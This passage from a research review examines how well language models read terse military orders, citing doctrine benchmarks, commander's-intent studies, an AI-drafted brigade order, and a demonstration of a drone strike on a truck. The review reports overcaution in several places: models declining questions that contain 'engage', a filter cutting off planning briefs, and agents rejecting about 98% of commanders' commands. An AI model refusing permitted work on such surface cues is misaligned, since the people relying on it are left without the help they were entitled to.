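| Takubo and colleagues | No | Yes, with definitions supplied | No, the planner supplies it | Only priorities the speaker states |
| Ameri and colleagues | No | Yes, 13 intents | Missing targets, without a separate score | No |
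| Huo and colleagues | Partly, through questions and polite requests | Little | No | No |
| Chang and colleagues, Changi | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chang and colleagues, follow-up | No | Yes | Only spotting omissions in readbacks | No |

The only experiment that tests understanding of purpose used long descriptions, and its human readers did poorly. The others show that models can turn clipped commands into known actions, with varying success. They don't test whether a model would notice that a known action no longer serves the commander's aim.

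The spacecraft test would be easy to adapt. The researchers could replace the sentence that ranks observation above speed with one saying that engineers on the ground suspect a cracked solar panel. A model that understood the purpose should put observation first. If the new sentence said that another craft needs the same orbit by noon, the model should put speed first. The form, the checker and the exact answer key could stay as they are.

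## Tests of military vocabulary and doctrine

The prompt for the spacecraft system defined the terms the model had to handle, but an ordinary order leaves its terms undefined because the sender assumes the reader learned them in training. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, describe an early language model that summarised documents for US Army analysts during a large technology experiment. The model often did well but faltered on text full of Army jargon. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a NATO research team also stressed the need for accurate knowledge of military language, especially in chatbots.

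### Everyday verbs with fixed meanings

Suppose a company commander radios, "Fix the enemy at the ford until noon." A reader who knows only everyday English can rule out "repair" and will probably settle on "deal with", as in fixing a problem. That inference is sensible, but it could send a platoon into an assault that nobody wanted. In the Army's sense, "fix" means to keep the enemy in place, so the platoon would fail if it drove the enemy off before noon. It could carry out the order from across the river, with enough fire to make leaving dangerous.

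"Secure the bridge" can mislead in the same way. In everyday English, a platoon has secured a bridge once it occupies the bridge unopposed. By the Army's definition, the platoon must also keep enemy fire off the bridge, including fire from a mortar three kilometres away.

Neither verb looks like jargon, so a reader has no obvious reason to look it up, and the order is complete and plausible with the everyday meaning. A reader who has never learned the military meaning can't work it out by reasoning more.

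### Abbreviations and context

A reader can at least see that an abbreviation needs decoding. Like soldiers, clinicians write in a hurry for colleagues who share their shorthand, and those colleagues sometimes misread it. *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning* cites Malaysian figures in which 9% to 12% of physicians had made wrong diagnoses and given wrong treatments because of misinterpreted abbreviations.

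In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) asked models to expand 100 pieces of shorthand from hospital discharge notes, with very little context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96% right, Llama 3.3 70B 83% and Llama 3.1 8B 64%. Even the sample answer in the researchers' prompt contains a near miss. It expands "creat" as "creatine", but a clinician who writes "high creat" means creatinine, a different substance.

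Models did better on terms that appeared more often in their training text, but how often clinicians use a term is only weakly correlated (0.15) with how often it appears online. Every model except Claude got "AVSS" ("afebrile, vital signs stable") wrong. The term occurs 10,766 times in the hospital notes, but the researchers estimate that only 12 documents in Dolma, a public training collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, use it in that sense.

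The abbreviations that a battalion's staff type to each other every day are probably like AVSS, common in the unit and rare anywhere else.

Training a model on notes similar to those in the test can help. MeLLaMA, a medical model trained partly on notes from the same hospital database, scored 84%, against 61% for the Llama 2 model it started from. Two medical models built on the newer Llama 3, without such an obvious overlap with the test data, did no better than Llama 3 itself. For an army, this suggests that training on a unit's own message logs would help more than training on a larger amount of general military text.

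Many abbreviations have several expansions. In Malaysian medical notes, "MR" can be a man's title, a leaking heart valve (mitral regurgitation) or a slow-acting drug (modified release). Jia and colleagues also used an older set of 59 such abbreviations, with 147 meanings in total, each shown in a snippet from a real note. Llama 3.3 70B gave the right expansion from the surrounding text 76% of the time. Some snippets made this easier by spelling out the term first, with "enterocutaneous fistula" before "EC fistula", which a short order is unlikely to do. The best models may do considerably better than Llama, and the researchers didn't run Claude on this set because it might have seen the set in training.

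Knowing who wrote a message can also help in expanding its abbreviations. *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* describes software that expands "PCI" as "percutaneous coronary intervention", a procedure to open a blocked artery, when the note comes from cardiology. The sender's unit could help in the same way with a military order. "Decon" probably means "decontaminate" if it comes from a chemical defence company and "deconflict" if it comes from an air controller. But a chemical defence company might also mean "deconflict", since it has to keep its trucks out of other units' way.

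A fair test of military abbreviations needs many cases where a less common expansion is correct. Otherwise, a program could score well by always giving the most common one.

### Questions about doctrine

*SALUTE*, by Park, In and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough public test of whether models know doctrine. They collected US military publications and official defence news and set aside 1,200 passages. Qwen3-30B wrote questions and reference answers from these passages, then made four-option multiple-choice versions of the questions. GPT-5 discarded questions it judged unclear, unsupported or too easy, leaving 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice ones. Five practitioners from a defence company checked 400 of these and accepted them all, though an item could fail one criterion and still be accepted.

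Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked the open answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 72.3 |
| Salute-LLM (8B, trained on defence text) | 86.0% | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.1% | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 49.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 63.0% | 60.8 |

GPT-5's lead may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5 also filtered the questions and would tend to remove those whose listed answers differed from its own. A third of the multiple-choice questions are about news, which were easier for the models. On the 648 doctrine questions, Qwen3-8B scored 74% and Salute-LLM scored 83%, as calculated from the detailed results.

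Salute-LLM started as the untuned version of Qwen3-8B, which scored 72.0% on the full multiple-choice test. Training on defence publications raised the score to 78.5%, and training on questions and answers, most of them general but many about defence, raised it to 85.1%. A last stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers, added about one point. The same process produced the defence training questions and the test questions, so Salute-LLM may have learned the style of the test as well as the doctrine.

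Park and colleagues also let Qwen3-8B search a collection of text from which they had removed the passages behind the test questions. This made the comparison with Salute-LLM fair, since Salute-LLM hadn't seen those passages either. Qwen3-8B's multiple-choice score rose only from 77.3% to 80.9%, and Park and colleagues conclude that retrieval can't fully replace training. But a headquarters would keep its manuals in the collection, so looking up a definition should help more than this result suggests, provided the software can detect that an ordinary-looking word like "fix" needs looking up.

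A newer general model can also outperform an older specialised one. Ruiz and Sell trained a 7B model, TRACLM, on Army publications and tested it on 577 multiple-choice questions from officer education. It scored 69.9%, compared with 60.8% for a general chatbot built on the same base model. Llama 3 8B, a newer general model, scored 72.9%.

Specialised training can damage other skills that a model needs to read orders. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, found that medical training could lower a model's accuracy with patients' measurements by more than 30% relative to its base model. A model also needs to handle numbers accurately to read an order full of times, distances and grid references.

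*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of US rules on the law of war, the use of force and military ethics with 519 multiple-choice questions. The 20 models in its results table scored between 81% and 95%. These high scores are weak evidence of careful reading, because some questions are easy to guess. One question is about an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. Its wrong options are that any civilian deaths make an attack unlawful and that there are no restrictions at all, which leaves only the moderate answer.

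The refusals are more relevant to reading orders. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined some questions about weapons control status, apparently because of terms like "engage" and "hostile intent". Refusals were rare, at most 1.7% for any model, and the count includes answers that didn't name an option. Even so, a model that refuses questions containing "engage" would be unreliable for reading orders that use the word routinely.

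### Using a term inside an order

Asking a model for the doctrinal meaning of "fix" tells it that the word has one, a hint it doesn't get when it reads the word in an order.

The nearest example of a model having to apply terms without that hint is a single exchange that Ruiz and Sell printed to demonstrate TRACLM. They asked which principle of supply matters most for getting "Class III and Class V" to an armoured brigade as it advances away from its support area. Zephyr, a general 7B model, took Class III to be consumables and Class V to be repair parts, while TRACLM correctly took them to be fuel and ammunition. Zephyr's guesses are plausible, since an advancing brigade does need spare parts, but a convoy that acted on them would bring the tanks no ammunition. The example was hand-picked, the models were small ones from 2024, and the prompt was a question, not an order.

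Senders can also misuse terms. One of SALUTE's training examples explains that "dynamic target" is incorrect because dynamic targeting is a process, not a kind of target. An outsider would probably take a dynamic target to be one that moves. A model that knows the rule would avoid this mistake, but it would still have to work out what an officer meant by "two dynamic targets north of the river".

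None of these studies tests whether a model applies a doctrinal definition when it reads a terse order. A simple test would give the model the order "Fix the enemy at the ford until noon", followed by a report at ten o'clock that the enemy is starting to withdraw. A model using the doctrinal meaning of "fix" should try to stop the withdrawal, while one that takes the word to mean "deal with" should let the enemy go. The researchers would also ask the model to define "fix" in a separate conversation.

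If a model defines a verb correctly but still lets the enemy leave, it isn't applying the definition, and an instruction to read verbs in their doctrinal sense may be enough. A model that gets both the definition and the action wrong needs a glossary. The test should also include civilian speakers, such as a mayor who asks the police to "secure the bridge" for a parade, to catch models that apply military definitions to everyone.

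### Finding the tasks that nobody listed

Doctrine expects a staff that receives an order to know the definitions of its terms and also to work out which tasks it implies, in a step called mission analysis. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on this step in *MA-Bench*, using ten fictional crises written by planning experts.

For each crisis, the model receives 10 to 12 documents, including the order, intelligence reports and the commander's first guidance. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict. The model must write a brief of up to 3,000 words on 12 subjects, including the higher commander's intent, the limits on action and the "specified, implied, and essential tasks".

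Experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no items for marking the briefs. Most are things a good brief should establish, weighted 9, 5 or 2 by importance. The rest are harmful mistakes, such as treating a moderately confident assessment as fact, and are weighted 9 or 5.

score = (weight of requirements met − weight of mistakes made) / total weight of requirements

If a brief met three requirements weighted 9, 5 and 2 but made one mistake weighted 9, it would score (16 − 9) / 16, or 0.44. If it missed only the requirement weighted 2 and made no mistake, it would score 14 / 16, or 0.88.

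Muse Spark 1.3 came first with a score of 0.57, and got 62% of all items right. Grok 4.6 scored 0.54, Claude Opus 5 0.51 and GPT-6 Astra 0.49. These differences are within the margin of error because the test had only ten crises. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that combined several facts and 33% of those that the model had to infer. Results also varied by subject.

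| Part of the brief | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Required and forbidden actions | 72% |
| Higher mission and intent | 66% |
| Restated mission | 55% |
| Specified, implied and essential tasks | 42% |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander needs | 31% |

The published results don't separate implied tasks from tasks listed in the order, so the 42% doesn't measure how well models infer tasks. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have released every verdict, so it should be possible to count the two kinds separately.

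The 66% score for intent mostly reflects how well models found and restated the commander's intent. Applying it is harder, as one of Claude Opus 5's briefs shows. The commander's approach was to protect Cuban civilians. The brief listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for the release of evidence of killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. The model may still have understood the connection, and might have explained it if asked directly.

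The word limit accounted for some of the missed requirements. The researchers cut off 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 briefs at 3,000 words, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.70 without the limit. At least 60% of the unmet requirements were omissions, while fewer than 2% involved a wrong or unsupported statement. No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so it is unclear how many of these requirements a good staff would also have missed under the same limit.

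The count of harmful mistakes, three to five per brief, is less reliable. GPT-5.6 did the marking, and the researchers compared a sample of its verdicts with those of four trained planners. The reported figures imply that the planners found about 7 mistakes and GPT-5.6 about 19 on the 42 harmful-mistake checks where the planners reached a majority. Confusing wording may explain some of this disagreement, since "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present, and the researchers later corrected 13 items. The planners and GPT-5.6 agreed much more closely about requirements.

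Refusals were a larger problem here than in the multiple-choice test of military rules. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs, including all five for one crisis.

The documents for each crisis total between 36,000 and 243,000 characters, so these models had far more information than the reader of a terse order. In one respect this makes their weakness at inference more worrying, because the facts they needed were usually there. But a model can also miss a fact in a dozen documents that it would have used in a two-page order, and the experiment didn't include a short version of any crisis to test this.

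## Military exercises, trials and demonstrations

MA-Bench had no human planners for comparison, but an older experiment with serving officers gives some idea of how often trained people diverge from what their commander wants, even with a shared doctrine and plenty of time.

### Sixteen company commanders

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, ran a simulation with four active US Army battalions. Each battalion commander and his staff turned a brigade order into a battalion order that included a statement of his intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders from it and briefed them back to him. The company commanders had a full written order, a stated intent and something close to a confirmation brief, far more than the reader of a terse order gets.

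The researchers then devised two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company could no longer carry out its task but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, it finished its task more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do. The company commanders thought aloud on video about what they would do, and the battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether their responses matched what he had expected.

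The study produced 32 responses, of which the battalion commanders accepted 17. Shattuck and Woods discounted six of those. In three, the company commander had misinterpreted his information and stayed where he was, which happened to be what the battalion commander wanted. In the other three, the company commander chose a substantially different action, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

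| What counts as a match | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander accepted it | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| He accepted it, and it wasn't a coincidence | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| He accepted it, it wasn't a coincidence, and the action was the same | 11 of 32 | 34% |

The researchers' headline figure is 34%, but 44% is probably the better measure of understanding. The battalion commander knows what he meant, so there is little reason to overrule him when he accepts a different action, though a mistake that happens to turn out well doesn't show understanding.

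Even that figure may be too low. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) points out that the battalion commanders seem to have compared each response with the action they had in mind, rather than with the full range of actions their intent allowed. If fog comes down on the scouts watching the bridge, for example, their platoon leader may expect them to move up to the road. If they move down to the riverbank instead, they fail by this stricter standard, even if they can warn him just as well from there. Some of the 15 rejected responses may also have satisfied the commander's intent in a way he did not expect.

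The sample is also small. If the 32 responses were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 36% to 69% for the battalion commanders' own figure and from 20% to 52% for the strictest figure. The real uncertainty is greater, because each officer responded twice and each order went to four officers. The results also don't estimate how often officers misread an order when events go as expected, because the researchers chose situations that broke the plan.

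Few of the failures that Shattuck and Woods describe involved language. Successful company commanders first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, then referred to the intent statement and considered neighbouring units. Unsuccessful ones generally didn't mention the intent. One planned a move he had no time to complete. Others refused to act without more information, or stuck to their assigned task after a nearby event had put the larger aim at risk. But in some cases battalion and company commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant, so even career officers don't always share the fixed definitions that make short orders possible.

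Shattuck and Woods also blame the orders. The intent statements often prescribed a detailed method, which was useful only while the plan held. They suggest, among other things, checking understanding by asking how the intent applies in hypothetical situations. An operator could do the same with drones that are about to lose radio contact, by asking what they will do if the fog thickens or a second column appears. A wrong answer would reveal a misreading even if the drones had repeated the order back perfectly.

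### Later studies of intent

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. In *Command Intent*, edited by Stouffer and Farley (2008), Stewart reviewed eight studies of how well subordinates share a commander's intent. None of the other seven is a replication, but they suggest that the divergence wasn't limited to those four battalions.

In a multinational headquarters exercise, staff in several countries judged whether statements were true or false in light of the commander's intent. The commander, a US Marine major general, helped word the statements and selected them, so the answer key came from the person whose intent it was. In one analysis, staff were right 70% of the time; guessing would give about 50%. Staff in countries where English isn't the main language did worse than the others but were just as confident, so they had no more reason than the others to ask for clarification.

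In an Australian experiment, brigade commanders and their subordinates ranked possible reactions to short scenarios. In one case, three subordinates largely agreed with each other but not with their commander. Many tests of implicature take their answer key from a vote. If the researchers had done that with these officers, they would have marked the commander wrong about his own intent.

Armies also differ in what they expect subordinates to do with an order. Stewart describes a survey in which 30 British and 30 American officers chose what mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80% of the British chose the higher commander's intent and none chose the assigned task, while about 40% of the Americans chose intent and 30% the task. He calls any interpretation of these results speculative. If the difference is real, a model trained mostly on American orders might persist with a task that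 a British commander would expect it to drop.

A written statement of intent can omit the purpose. Stewart discusses 35 intent statements from US training exercises. Only eight gave the higher-level goals, and more than a third of the content of the 35 statements was about the plan, which the order covers elsewhere. The exercises didn't simulate activity by higher headquarters, so the officers may have had little to say about its goals. Still, software that looks for the purpose in the paragraph labelled "intent" may not find it.

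Practice and plain statement both seem to help people. In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014), 166 soldiers in 49 teams discussed "what if" scenarios with their leader for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, subordinates' answers matched the leader's significantly better than before. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from taking the measures a second time.

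*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) compared how people ranked possible courses of action in a simulated police task. The results support the idea that people interpret a leader's intent more similarly when the leader's values are explicit. Stating values explicitly would be easy to try with a machine. For example, the eleven-word sentence "Better to lose a drone than lose sight of the road" would settle many cases that an order doesn't mention.

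### An order drafted from speech

At Fort Polk in Louisiana, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models to write orders during a training rotation. Three captains from its staff describe the exercise in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The lead plans officer stood between a whiteboard and a map and talked through a complex defence for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed what they said, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the correct format.

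The staff also used an AI tool to list the specified and implied tasks, limits and deadlines in the division's order, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. Over the rotation, the staff produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which left subordinate units the two thirds of the planning time that Army practice reserves for them.

The captains found several kinds of error across the planning cycle:

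- wrong unit designations
- phase lines (lines on the map used to coordinate movement) in inverted form
- plausible names for control measures that didn't exist in the original order
- travel-time calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes

The section chiefs caught these errors because they checked everything the tools produced. The captains warn that any of these errors could have led to friendly fire or a missed meeting between units if it had reached a published order. The captains give no counts and don't separate errors in the spoken-order task from errors elsewhere, so readers can't calculate an error rate from their account. They also helped introduce the tools they were assessing.

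Every error on the list is something the model added or got wrong, but most of the unmet requirements on MA-Bench were omissions. The tasks were different, but part of the contrast may arise because omissions are harder to notice when checking a draft. A fire support officer can spot an unfamiliar name, but nothing in the draft shows that a sentence is missing. The staff could look for omissions by checking the draft against each instruction in the transcript.

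Transcription can also remove part of the message. If a planner taps the map and says "they'll come through here", the transcript records the words but not the place. A model that has to fill in every field of a form may then supply a likely name, which is one way an invented control measure could arise. The planner can prevent this by naming the place aloud, or the software can leave a visible blank, as the spacecraft system did.

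This was much easier than reading a terse order. The model had 20 minutes of explanation from the people who had made the plan, and they were still in the building when it produced the draft. The staff did not let the AI decide the commander's intent or authorise fire. The exercise shows that a model can save time turning a long explanation into a formal order if people who know the plan check the result.

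### When the team trusts the machine

Human review of software output works only if the reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team used Scale AI's Donovan system, which ran GPT-4o. Early on, the team asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

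That mistake resembles a missing constraint in an order. The plan was complete enough to discuss and begin carrying out, so nothing prompted the team to ask what was missing. The section chiefs at Fort Polk, by contrast, had specific names, units and times to verify. A commander who approves a drone plan on a screen may be more like the wargame team, particularly if the last 20 plans were fine.

Wilcox and Metcalf draw a stronger conclusion from another exercise that month, in which Army strategists proposed a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan raised Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative models can't reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about situations without precedent.

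The exercise doesn't support that claim very well. The human students missed Taiwan too, and neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned it. A model that doesn't raise a topic unprompted may still be able to discuss it, and the students could have asked it which regional issues they had neglected. At Fort Polk, the brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write hard questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. Inferring why somebody said something is also abduction in the usual sense, and models newer than GPT-4o often do it correctly. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it is more useful as a warning about how people treat a model's answer than as a test of what the model can infer.

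### A truck in California

In these exercises, a misreading would have appeared in a document that somebody could correct. Connecting a model to vehicles removes some of that protection. Researchers quoted by Defense One (2026) note that a drone that only follows waypoints "cannot misinterpret an instruction", but an AI agent can.

In February 2026 the company Scout AI released a video of such a system, called Fury, controlling a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. The order was to destroy "the blue truck 500m East of the airfield". Scout AI (2026) says that Fury drew up a plan, submitted it to the commander for approval, gave each vehicle its task in ordinary language and adjusted the plan during the mission.

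According to TechSpot, a model with more than 100 billion parameters did the planning and passed tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicles. The ground vehicle drove to its position and launched the drones, one of which exploded against the truck. NextGen Defense adds that another drone kept watch and produced a report afterwards.

TechSpot describes the strike as happening "without real-time human intervention". This is compatible with the commander's approval if the commander approved the plan and then didn't intervene while the vehicles carried it out. The approval still matters for judging how well Fury interprets orders, because a person could have stopped a misreading before the vehicles moved.

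The order left fairly little to infer. It gave the action, the type of target, its colour, and a distance and direction from a landmark. "Destroy" is also less likely to be misread than "fix", since blowing up a truck satisfies the everyday meaning. The distance is the least certain part, because it could be measured from the airfield's centre or from its boundary. If the airfield is two kilometres long from west to east, a point 500 metres east of the centre is still inside it, and a point 500 metres east of the boundary is a kilometre further on. The difference would not matter if there were only one blue truck in the area.

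If there were two blue trucks, the order would be more like the maintenance instructions in Ji and colleagues' experiment, where agents that acted on an ambiguous description usually affected something they shouldn't have. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives "find the red vehicle" as an example of a command Fury should accept. That command is reasonable in an empty field, but less so in a car park, where several vehicles could be red. A fair test would include both settings, and in the car park it would count as a success if the software asked which vehicle was meant.

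Some models might not carry out such an order. Defense One reports on a paper in which agents based on well-known language models rejected about 98% of commands from military commanders. The rate must depend heavily on the task, since refusals were rare on ARMOR's multiple-choice questions. Scout AI's chief executive told reporters that the company retrains general models for military work, which might reduce refusals. That alone wouldn't help a model interpret an ambiguous order, and a model that refuses less often will act on more of its misreadings.

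### What one success is worth

The demonstration shows that a chain of models can turn a short, specific order into a physical strike on the intended target. This is evidence of feasibility because a failure at any step, from parsing the order to flying the drone, could have prevented the strike.

It says very little about how often the system misreads orders. Suppose a system reads *n* independent orders without a mistake. A common way to find the highest plausible misreading rate, *p*, is to ask which rate would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

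(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

| Orders read without a mistake | Highest plausible misreading rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One success rules out only a system that fails almost every time. The test orders also have to resemble those the system will receive in service. A system that reads the blue truck order correctly 299 times might still misread "hold position".

Companies can also choose which attempts to publish. Suppose one system misreads 5% of orders and another misreads half. If each gets a single attempt, the better system is 1.9 times as likely to succeed (0.95 / 0.5). If each gets five attempts and its maker publishes the best, the better system will almost certainly have a success to show, but the worse one will too 97% of the time. The video would then barely help viewers tell the two systems apart. Scout AI's release doesn't give the number of attempts.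 The company told reporters that it expected the system to need at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy.

### The orchestrator contest

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, the government contest whose guidance contains the Line Bravo order, could supply the missing counts. It offers up to $100 million in awards. DIU opened it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group on 13 January 2026 and closed entries on 25 January. Entrants go through increasingly difficult trials, called sprints, and drop out if they fail to complete one. Those that do well can move directly into contracts to supply the software at scale.

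On 19 November 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department said it would publish the results when the challenge is complete. The announcement included no error rates and no description of how the entrants had handled incomplete orders.

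To judge how well the software reads orders, it would be useful to know how many it read correctly at the first attempt, how often it requested clarification, and how often it left out a required action or took one the order did not support. A list of winners would not be enough, because the vehicles could complete a sprint by reaching the right places after the operator had rephrased the command three times.

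Elimination also makes the surviving entrants look more accurate than they are. Suppose ten entrants each misread 10% of orders, and only those that read 20 orders without an error pass a sprint. Each has a 12% chance of passing, but there is a 73% chance that at least one will. Any that passed would look better than the others, although all ten have the same error rate. To correct for this, DIU could test the finalists on orders that were not used to select them, and give the same orders to human crews. The officers who wrote the orders could then judge the responses without knowing which came from software.
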